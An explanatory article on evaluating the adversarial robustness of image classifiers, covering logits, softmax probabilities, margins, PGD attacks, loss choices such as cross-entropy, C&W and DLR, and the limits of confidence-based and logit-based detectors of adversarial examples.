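# Logits, probabilities and margins in measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

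## What a classifier outputs and how adversarial robustness is counted

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "ship". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, using labelled examples. A network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on one that someone has deliberately altered slightly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that its answers stay right under such alterations. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the classifier and counting the images it still gets right.

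An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, then uses the softmax function to convert the logits into probabilities. An evaluator can use either logits or probabilities to guide an attack and to describe its result. For a given set of attacked images, both give the same number of misclassifications. But an attack guided by one can be much stronger than an attack guided by the other.

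### From pixels to a predicted class

CIFAR-10, the data set behind most of the figures below, holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each one enters the network as 3,072 numbers, one for every pixel and colour channel. The network's layers turn these into a shorter list of numbers, the features $h$. The last layer is linear: for each class $k$ it multiplies the features by a list of weights, sums the products and adds a constant:

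$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The results $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the logits, one for each of the $K$ classes. They have no unit or fixed range and can be negative. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

These are the softmax probabilities, and the largest is the classifier's confidence. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions made with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A variant divides every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before taking the exponentials. A large $T$ makes the probabilities more equal, and a small $T$ pushes the top probability towards 1.

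Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is on an image, a loss. The usual one is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it in both currencies:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

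The cross-entropy loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Invented numbers for a three-class network illustrate how these quantities change between a photograph of a cat and an attacked version, which is a slightly altered copy.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | $T$ | Softmax probabilities | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
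|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.170 | cat |
| Original | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 2 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 0.464 | cat |
| Attacked | 2.4, 2.6, 0.9 | 1 | 0.409, 0.500, 0.091 | 0.894 | dog |
| Attacked | 2.4, 2.6, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.119, 0.881, 0.000 | 2.127 | dog |

Temperature changes the probabilities and the loss a good deal and never changes the predicted class. The reason is one line of algebra. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is

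$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{T}\right)$$

which is above 1 exactly when $z_i$ is larger than $z_j$. In exact arithmetic, then, softmax keeps the classes in the order in which the logits put them.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker must be limited in how much they can change an image, because otherwise they could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that every evaluation should state a threat model: the attacker's goal, what they know and what they may do. In most work on images, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may change the image only up to a perturbation limit $\epsilon$. The most common version limits the change to each pixel value separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

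For CIFAR-10 the usual cap is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 on which computers store pixel values. Software often rescales those values to run from 0 to 1, so papers write the limit as 8/255, about 0.031. A pixel value of 120 may therefore become anything from 112 to 128. An adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is then any image $x'$ that meets three conditions:

- the largest logit at $x'$ belongs to a class other than $y$;
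- no pixel value of $x'$ differs from that of $x$ by more than $\epsilon$;
- every pixel value of $x'$ is a legal one, between 0 and 1.

Other data sets and norms have other usual limits. Croce and Hein's tests use 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Robustness figures are comparable only if they were measured with the same limit and norm.

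A cap on how much each pixel can change is a crude model of a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues call this family of threat models highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing such a test does not imply robustness under those conditions.

### How projected gradient descent searches

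There are too many allowed images to check them all. With whole-number pixel values, a cap of 8 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 numbers, or roughly $10^{3780}$ images around a single photograph. An attack therefore has to search, and it does so using the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each pixel value is increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss rises.

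The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made common:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the loss, usually the cross-entropy.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
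4. Move each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
5. Project: pull any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
6. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the loss,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

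In the earlier example of a pixel with value 120, suppose the attack uses steps of size 2 and a random start at 125. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays at 128 until the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues used steps of this size on CIFAR-10, taking seven during training and twenty in their hardest test. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

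The formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a very small gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero does not move it.

### Counting what survives

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Images that it got wrong before the attack normally count as failures, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered images. (Papers differ on whether the original image must have been classified correctly for $x'$ to count as adversarial, so the denominator is worth a look.)

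Whether an attacked image counts as correctly classified depends only on which class scores highest. Softmax preserves the order of the classes at any temperature, so scoring a saved set of attacked images from probabilities gives the same robust accuracy as scoring it from logits.

The choice matters earlier, in the loss that guides the search. Cross-entropy only approximates the attacker's goal, which is a misclassification. The attacked cat in the table has a loss of 0.894 and is classified as a dog, while an image with probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of the other two has a higher loss, 0.916, and is classified correctly. A loss built directly from differences between logits tracks the decision more closely, and on the same network the two losses can lead PGD to different images. Temperature also affects the search. When Croce and Hein divided one network's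 logits by a constant, every decision stayed the same, but the robust accuracy measured with PGD on the cross-entropy changed.

Measures that go beyond right or wrong, such as how strong an adversarial example is or how close a surviving image came to failing, depend on which numbers they use and on what scale. For the attacked cat image, the classifier makes the same mistake with a confidence of 0.500 at temperature 1 and 0.881 at temperature 0.1. Dividing the logits by 0.1 also widens the gap between the dog and cat logits from 0.2 to 2. Any graded measure should therefore be reported with the numbers used and their scale.

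### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An adversarial example proves that the classifier fails on that image, but an attack that finds none proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore distinguishes adversarial robustness, which requires that no adversarial example exist within the limit, from adversarial accuracy, which requires only that one particular attack has not found any. So the robust accuracy measured with a finite attack on a given set of test images is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images.

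Stronger attacks lowered the bound for one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against single-step FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Croce and Hein later tested a network from the same work that had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a previously reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. They used AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks, which counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds, and measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

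A correction of three percentage points is small compared with some others. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published networks without random components. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, including 8 for which it was more than 30.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the argument in terms of loss. The true adversarial risk is the average, over test images, of the highest loss anywhere within the limit. An attack reaches some loss, which cannot be above that maximum, so the measured risk is biased downwards. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

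$$\text{obscurity} = \text{true adversarial risk} - \text{risk measured with the attack}$$

A network can score high because it has few adversarial examples or because the attack has trouble finding them, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone. In one set of tests, a CIFAR-10 defence called PixelDefend scored 75% under the original style of evaluation but below 10% under a stronger attack. The attacks in these tests maximised a logit-based loss, but they also replaced gradients with estimates from random trial steps where gradients were of no use, so the fall cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

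Changing only the loss does change the bound, though. When Croce and Hein ran one version of PGD with the same step size on 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a margin loss on the logits. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have credited those networks with an average of about four points of robustness they do not have, and the gap is much larger on some individual networks.

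Gradient masking is the extreme case. A gradient attack fails because the gradient is zero, too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction, as *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation limit, and an attack that uses another loss or no gradients may find them.

Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Where one exists, it can be close to the upper bound found by an attack. For one MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%. Such proofs remain hard to get for most networks, so nearly every published robustness figure is an upper bound whose tightness depends on the strength of the attack.

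### A different quantity with a similar name

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns whether an adversarial example exists within the limit, from probabilistic robustness, which concerns the chance of hitting one when the perturbation is drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a randomly perturbed image keeps the correct class's logit above all the others. This is not a softmax probability, and an evaluator can estimate it without computing a softmax. A softmax probability comes from a single image and involves no random draw, so a confidence of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of perturbations are harmless.

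Confusing adversarial robustness with robustness to random noise can make a network that fails under attack look almost perfectly robust. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and a clean accuracy of 94.85%. Its robust accuracy was 0.0% under both twenty-step PGD and AutoAttack. Its probabilistic robustness to uniform noise of radius 0.03, close to 8/255, was 97.64%, counted only on images it had classified correctly without noise. Essentially every image had adversarial examples nearby, but random noise seldom produced one. For a rarer fault, Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

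The two quantities can rank networks in opposite orders. In 2026 experiments by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, a small CIFAR-10 network trained for probabilistic robustness scored 80.62% on that measure at a noise scale of 0.2, while a network with standard PGD training scored 77.03%. Under PGD attack, the first network's accuracy was 32.53% and the second's was 45.80%.

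## Choosing what to read from an adversarial example: logits, probabilities or margins

After a successful attack, an evaluator often wants to judge how strong the adversarial example is. "Strong" might mean that the image also fools other networks, or that it stays misclassified after small further changes. Researchers have tried to estimate strength from the classifier's output, using the top logit, the confidence or the difference between two classes. These measures can rank the same images in opposite orders because each discards different information.

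### What each quantity keeps

Softmax turns the logits (5, 3, 1) into probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. It turns (105, 103, 101) into exactly the same probabilities. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(c)$, which cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(z_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + c)} = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Softmax therefore removes only the overall level of the logits. At temperature 1, the logarithm of the ratio of two exact probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For example, $\log(0.867/0.117)$ is about 2, which is 5 minus 3. A thousand logits contain 999 independent differences, and softmax preserves all of them.

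A logit's raw value is an odd thing to rely on, because the training loss doesn't fix it. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding 100 to each constant $b_k$ in a finished network's last layer would raise every logit by 100 without changing any prediction, probability or loss. Doubling the last layer's weights and constants would double the logits, also without changing the predictions. So a top logit of 40 may be extreme for one network and ordinary for another.

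A logit margin is the difference between two logits, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it, but multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the margin by ten. The margin also leaves out the logits of all other classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, suppose the correct class has a logit 2 higher than the runner-up's. Its probability is about 0.881 if the other 998 logits are far lower, but about 0.007 if they all equal the runner-up's. The probability margin depends on all the classes, because every logit enters the sum in the softmax denominator.

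The table compares three sets of logits, with the first class as the correct one and probabilities as 32-bit arithmetic stores them.

| Quantity | (5, 3, 1) | (105, 103, 101) | (50, 30, 10) | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top logit | 5 | 105 | 50 | All other classes |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1, $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$, $4.2 \times 10^{-18}$ | The overall level |
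| Confidence | 0.867 | 0.867 | 1 | The level, and how the other classes share the rest |
| Logit margin | 2 | 2 | 20 | The level and the third class |
| Probability margin | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1 | The level, and nearly all detail close to 1 |

The logits (50, 30, 10) are ten times the first set and give the same prediction. Their exact top probability is about 0.999999998. The 32-bit format common in machine learning has no number between 0.99999994 and 1, so it stores this probability as exactly 1. With only a few classes, the same happens for any lead of more than about 17 over the runner-up. In a table printed to three decimals, a lead of 8 is enough for the probability to appear as 1.000.

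The small probabilities last longer. Floating-point numbers lie much closer together near zero than near 1, so the runner-up's $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ survives and its logarithm still gives the lead of 20. It becomes zero only when the lead passes about 100. (Rounding can also spoil the gradients that an attack follows, a matter for the later section on scale and precision.)

Saving the full list of logits from an attack is safest, because every other quantity in the table can be computed from it. The list has ten numbers per image on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet.

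### High confidence as a sign of strength

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, argued that it is a mistake to call an adversarial example stronger when the attacked network gives the wrong class more confidence, as researchers have often done. Their short paper contains two lemmas about softmax under limited precision and experiments on ImageNet.

One lemma shows that probabilities can saturate. If the arithmetic can hold no positive number smaller than $\delta$, a top probability above $1 - \delta$ becomes 1, and raising the top logit further does not change the probabilities.

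Ozbulak and colleagues altered a photograph of an arctic fox, which the network ResNet-50 had classified correctly with confidence 0.99, until the network classified it as "radio", and then kept altering it. Three of the resulting images had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, and all three had confidence 1. By comparison, the highest logit for any unaltered image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for the radio class was about 23. An evaluator who looked only at confidence would treat the three altered images as equally strong.

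According to the other lemma, the top probability does not increase when the top logit rises and another class's logit rises by more without overtaking it. As worded, this is too broad. If the logits rise from (5, 3, 4) to (7, 5.5, 4), the top probability increases from 0.665 to 0.786, because the third class loses most of its probability. The lemma does hold when only two classes have non-negligible probability.

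Ozbulak and colleagues created that situation by raising the logits of two target classes at once. After enough steps, these two classes hold nearly all the probability, so the confidence can stay just above 0.5 however large the logits become. In their example, which used a photograph of an apple, later versions of the adversarial image had higher top logits but lower confidence than earlier ones.

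They then used transfer, meaning whether an adversarial example made on one network also fools another, as an independent measure of strength. They started from 2,500 ImageNet images that three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified correctly. On each network they made a single-target and a two-target adversarial example from every image, which gave 7,500 of each kind. They ran each attack for about 500 steps and recorded the highest logit, the confidence and whether the image fooled the other two networks after every step.

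In the single-target attack, confidence jumped to 1 almost immediately, so one could not use it to tell the early images, few of which transferred, from the later ones, many of which did. In the two-target attack on VGG-16, confidence stayed near 0.6 while the share of images that also fooled ResNet-50 kept rising. The other pairs of networks showed the same overall pattern.

### Does a high logit mean a strong example?

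The experiments are good evidence against ranking adversarial examples by confidence. They are weaker evidence for ranking them by logits, because the attacks kept pixel values in the valid range but didn't limit how far an image could move from the original. The number of steps, the size of the change and the top logit could all grow together as transfer rose, so the experiments can't show which of them mattered.

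Ozbulak and colleagues write that adding a distance penalty would leave the results for logits and confidence unchanged, but these experiments did not test that. A hard cap on distance, such as 8/255, is also different from a penalty and may stop the logits from rising at all.

Their data processing also shaped the curves. They removed every image that had failed to transfer after 500 steps (200 to 500 images for each pair of networks), so the transfer rate among the remaining images was bound to reach 100%. The confidence of 0.6 in the two-target attack was also partly by design, because they adjusted the step sizes during the attack to keep confidence between 0.5 and 1. This shows that an attacker can disguise a transferable example as a low-confidence one, but not how often ordinary attacks produce such examples.

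Transfer is also only one sense in which an adversarial example can be strong. It matters when the attacker cannot see the network and must craft examples on another, but it has no bearing on robust accuracy when the attacker has full access. An evaluator might instead call an example strong because it needs only a tiny change to the image or because it survives added noise, and high logits do not establish either property.

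Ozbulak and colleagues write that relying on logits alone is "not sufficient", because the average logits fall quickly when an attack targets several classes. They call for a measure that accounts for both the size of the logits and their distribution across classes.

A simpler remedy for the two-target disguise is to look at the correct class. Suppose its logit is 10 and the two target classes have logits of 50 and 49.6. The confidence is only 0.599 because the two wrong classes share almost all the probability. The logit margin of the correct class is −40, and its probability is about $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$. The cross-entropy loss is 40.5, far above what a borderline example would produce. An evaluator who records the logit margin or the cross-entropy would therefore not mistake this image for a near miss.

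This remedy works within one network. Margins of −40 on one network and −4 on another may be equally serious failures, because the first network's logits may be ten times larger. Estimating distance from a margin also requires knowing how quickly the margin changes with the pixels.

### Detecting adversarial examples from logits

If attacks produce unusual logits, a program could use them to flag suspicious images. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, trained a small three-layer network to predict from an existing classifier's logits whether the classifier's answer is right. They compared it with a much simpler rule that accepts a prediction when its confidence is above a threshold.

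Their main score was the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a random correctly classified image gets a higher trust score than a random adversarial one, so guessing gives 50%. Their attacks included FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool. BIM repeats small FGSM steps, much as PGD does, and DeepFool searches for the nearest point where the decision changes.

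| Data set and attack | AUROC with a confidence threshold | AUROC with a network trained on logits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 76.0% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 85.6% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 14.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 95.0% | 89.0% |

Confidence separated the two groups quite well, but in the wrong direction. The BIM images usually had higher confidence than the genuine ones, which is why the score was 14.4%, far below 50%. A rule that flagged high-confidence images as adversarial would have scored 85.6%, so the 14.4% does not show that softmax destroyed the evidence.

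For DeepFool, the usual choice of flagging low-confidence images was correct, and the confidence threshold beat the logit detector on CIFAR-10. DeepFool stops soon after the decision changes, so its images had an average confidence of only 54.0%, against 94.8% for correctly classified images. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't know whether to flag low or high confidence, which is a weakness of using confidence alone.

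The comparison favors the detector, though, because Aigrain and Detyniecki trained it on 700 examples of each kind of image it was meant to catch, including all three attacks. The confidence rule had no training and used one number per image. A fairer test of logits against probabilities would train the same small network on the logarithms of the probabilities, which contain everything in the logits except their overall level. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the logits and how much from the training.

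The overall level of the logits might well help distinguish attacked images from genuine ones. On the MNIST network, the top logit averaged 16.5 for genuine images, 10.8 for BIM, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. The average over all ten logits was also lower for the attacked images. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can raise a class's probability more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's own.

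These logits moved in the opposite direction from those in the arctic fox experiment. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports that PGD usually raised the mean logit across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Since the direction changes with the attack, the data and the network, a rule such as "high logits are suspicious" can't work everywhere.

Researchers have also tested confidence on the related problem of out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging images unlike anything in the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that confidence has modest success at this despite its poor reputation, and attribute this partly to the shape of the decision boundaries that networks learn. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural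 Networks*, widened the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images by raising the softmax temperature and slightly perturbing the input.

A little algebra explains why temperature can help. When $T$ is large compared with the differences between logits,

$$p_i \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_i - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the mean logit. The top probability then tracks the top logit's lead over the mean and no longer saturates. For the logits (50, 30, 10), which give a stored confidence of exactly 1 at temperature 1, a temperature of 1,000 gives 0.340. The overall level is still missing, but the differences are visible again.

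### A threshold on the top logit

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, turned the earlier observation about extreme logits into a detector that needs no adversarial examples for training. For each class, they collected the top logits of correctly classified training images. They took the 25th and 75th percentiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and set the threshold at

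$$Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

The difference in brackets is the interquartile range. Any image whose top logit exceeds the threshold for the predicted class counts as adversarial. Separate thresholds were necessary because the distributions of genuine logits differed between classes and differed greatly between networks trained on the same data.

False alarms were rare. With $k = 3$, at most 0.07% of genuine images exceeded the threshold on any of the five networks. With $k = 1.5$, the usual setting for outliers in statistics, the figure ranged from 0.1% to 1.7%. The main results use the smallest $k$ that produced no false alarms, which was between 2.2 and 4.9 depending on the network. This choice was checked on both training and test images, so the absence of false alarms partly results from fitting to the test set.

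Their detection figures need more careful interpretation. For each class, they took the highest logit that any of their adversarial examples reached and calculated what fraction of the range from zero to that logit lay above the threshold. Averaged over classes, this fraction was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% for three ImageNet networks.

The paper presents these numbers as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, which would require counting images, but they measure how much of the range of logit values lies above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the most extreme adversarial example has a logit of 600. The method then covers 90% of the range, even if 499 of the 500 adversarial examples for that class have logits below 60 and go undetected.

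The choice of attack also favoured the detector. One of the two was the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which lets the user set how far the target class should lead the next class. Ozbulak and colleagues set this lead to 40 logits for one set of examples on ResNet-50. Any lead is enough to change the predicted class, so an attack that stops as soon as the class changes is much less likely to produce extreme logits.

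### Attackers who keep their logits ordinary

Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who has full access and knows about the threshold can simply require the logits to stay below it. They offer the method as a first filter that needs little computation rather than as a complete defence. They did not measure how much harder the extra constraint makes an attack.

Considering the logits alone, the constraint barely limits an attacker, since the target's logit only has to exceed the others. High confidence is still possible. If one logit is 20 and the other 999 in an ImageNet network are zero, the confidence is above 0.99999, and 20 is below the highest genuine logit for the radio class. Experiments would have to show whether an attacker can find pixels that produce such logits within a given perturbation limit.

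A related detector did undergo such an experiment. It assumes that adding random noise to an adversarial example partly undoes the attack, raising the logit of the true class relative to that of the predicted one. The detector adds noise, measures how the differences between logits change, and compares these changes with their mean and standard deviation on genuine images. Large deviations trigger an alarm, and the class whose change deviates most becomes the corrected prediction. Its inventors reported that it caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 1%.

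*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes an attack that makes the logits of an adversarial example imitate those of a genuine image. The attack cut the detection rate to below 2.2%, even with a higher false alarm rate of 5%. For a second detector, a classifier trained on the same kind of logit information, the detection rate fell to below 1.6%. Even after that classifier was trained on the imitation examples, an attacker who targeted the new detector directly could evade it.

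These detectors had access to the logits, but attackers still evaded them. An attacker who can compute gradients can steer the logits almost as easily as the probabilities, and can add a detector that reads logits to the loss. How well a detector works depends more on what the attacker knows than on whether the detector reads logits or probabilities.

All of these experiments are from 2019 or earlier, but the difficulty has persisted. Rojas (2025), in a master's thesis at Leiden University, writes that most detectors either fail when the attacker has full access or do not generalise from one type of attack to another. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, first released in 2024, covers 16 detectors that work on already trained networks and were designed for out-of-distribution images. It proposes testing every such detector on ordinary adversarial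 examples first, then working up to attackers who adapt to the detector, the hardest level.

### Confidence scores in an evaluation suite

Some evaluation software has built confidence into its standard measures. DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues presented in 2019, grades attacks partly by three averages of softmax probabilities over the successful adversarial examples:

- the average confidence of the adversarial class, which is the probability of the wrong class that the network predicts;
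- the average confidence of the true class, where a lower value indicates a stronger attack;
- the noise tolerance estimate, which is the gap between the predicted class's probability and the next largest one.

Two invented adversarial examples show how these can mislead. The first is the two-target image from earlier, with a logit of 10 for the correct class and logits of 50 and 49.6 for two wrong ones. The second is a borderline mistake, with a logit of 3 for the correct class and logits of 3.5 and 0 for two wrong ones.

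| Measure | Two-target example | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the adversarial class | 0.599 | 0.611 |
| Confidence of the true class | $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.371 |
| Noise tolerance estimate | 0.197 | 0.240 |
| Logit margin of the correct class | −40 | −0.5 |

The borderline example looks stronger than the two-target example when measured by the confidence of the adversarial class or by the noise tolerance estimate. Yet raising its correct logit by a little over 0.5 would restore the right answer, while the two-target example would need a rise of more than 40. The two-target example is correctly ranked as stronger when measured by the confidence of the true class or by the logit margin. The first two measures also saturate at 1 when an attack produces very large logit leads, so they stop distinguishing between examples.

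Several of Carlini's (2019) objections in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* apply to any average computed from the same images, though he does not single out the confidence scores.

The most basic problem is that some of the attacks did not work properly. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, where earlier work had reported 100%. A faulty attack may find only the easiest images, and the average confidence over those images is weak evidence of what a working attack would produce.

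A second objection concerns which images enter the average. DEEPSEC tested defences with adversarial examples made on an undefended network, and it used only those that had fooled that network. This left 134 of 1,000 images for one attack, LLC, and all 1,000 for a stronger variant, ILLC. Against one defence, LLC succeeded on 39% of its images and ILLC on 16.3%, which made the weaker attack look better. The confidence scores have the same flaw. Each attack's average covers only its own successes, so an attack that fools the network with high confidence on a few easy images can outrank one that fools it on every image.

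Carlini also found no error bars in DEEPSEC's results. He ran its FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so two runs of the same attack could easily differ by more than 10 points. Interpreting a small difference in average confidence would also require repeated runs, to measure how much that average varies.

Repeating runs does not fix a comparison between defences that uses DEEPSEC's average confidence of the adversarial class. A defence that only divided all logits by ten would lower this confidence and make the attack appear weaker, even though every predicted class would stay the same.

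## Choosing the loss that the attack maximises

An evaluator who runs PGD must choose a loss to maximise. Cross-entropy is the traditional choice, and the main alternatives use differences between logits. The choice changes the result by no more than a point or two on many adversarially trained networks, but by tens of points on a few.

### Five losses and their gradients

The gradient that PGD follows is a weighted sum of one pixel gradient per class:

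$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Each $\nabla_x z_i$ describes how the logit of class $i$ responds to every pixel, and it is a property of the network. The loss sets only the weight on each of these gradients, so two losses can be compared by their weights, one number per class.

In the table, $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit, $z_{(2)}$ the second largest and so on, and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker targets. $D$ is the denominator of the loss in question, and $m$ is the mean of the third- and fourth-largest logits. The gradients for the last three losses apply while the network classifies the image correctly. The last gradient also requires that $t$ is not ranked third or fourth.

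| Loss | Formula | Gradient with respect to the logits | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-class probability | $-p_y$ | $-p_y(1-p_y)$ for $y$; $p_y p_i$ for each other class | The level of the logits, and how the wrong classes share the rest |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | $p_y-1$ for $y$; $p_i$ for each other class | The same |
| C&W | $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$ | $-1$ for $y$; $1$ for the runner-up; $0$ elsewhere | The level, and every class but two |
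| DLR | $\dfrac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$ | $-(z_{(2)}-z_{(3)})/D^2$ for $y$; $1/D$ for the runner-up; $-(z_y-z_{(2)})/D^2$ for the third | The level, the scale, and every class below third |
| Targeted DLR | $\dfrac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)}-m}$ | $(m-z_t)/D^2$ for $y$; $1/D$ for $t$; $-(z_y-z_t)/(2D^2)$ for the third and the fourth | The level, the scale, and every class outside the formula |

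For logits of (5, 3, 1) with the first class correct, the formulas give these values. Targeted DLR needs at least four classes, so its row uses logits of (5, 3, 1, −1), with the second class as the target.

| Loss | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-class probability | −0.867 | (−0.115, 0.102, 0.014) |
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) |
| C&W | −2 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| DLR | −0.5 | (−0.125, 0.25, −0.125) |
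| Targeted DLR | −0.4 | (−0.12, 0.2, −0.04, −0.04) |

The gradients of the cross-entropy and of $-p_y$ point in the same direction, because the second is $p_y$ times the first. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so in exact arithmetic both losses produce the same steps. The steps differ in attacks that use the size of the gradient.

Maximising cross-entropy lowers the correct logit and raises every wrong one in proportion to its probability. Maximising C&W lowers the correct logit and raises only the highest wrong logit, with equal weight. Maximising DLR also lowers the third-highest logit, because that enlarges the denominator and brings the negative ratio closer to zero. Croce and Hein designed the denominator to favour images on which the correct logit and the highest wrong logit are nearly equal and both higher than the third. The denominator also makes the loss independent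 of the logits' scale. Multiplying logits of (5, 3, 1) by ten leaves DLR at −0.5 but changes C&W from −2 to −20.

When the target's logit $z_t$ is below $m$, targeted DLR gives the correct class a positive weight, so the attack slightly raises the correct logit while it raises the target's. The weight turns negative once $z_t$ exceeds $m$.

These weights can make PGD move the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the three logits at rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 3.0. Cross-entropy gives −0.133 × 1.0 + 0.117 × 0.9 + 0.016 × 3.0, or about +0.02, so PGD brightens the pixel. C&W gives −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1, so PGD darkens it. Brightening the pixel quickly closes the gap to the third class, which starts 4 behind, but slowly widens the gap to the second, which starts 2 behind. Which direction works better depends on how far the pixels can move.

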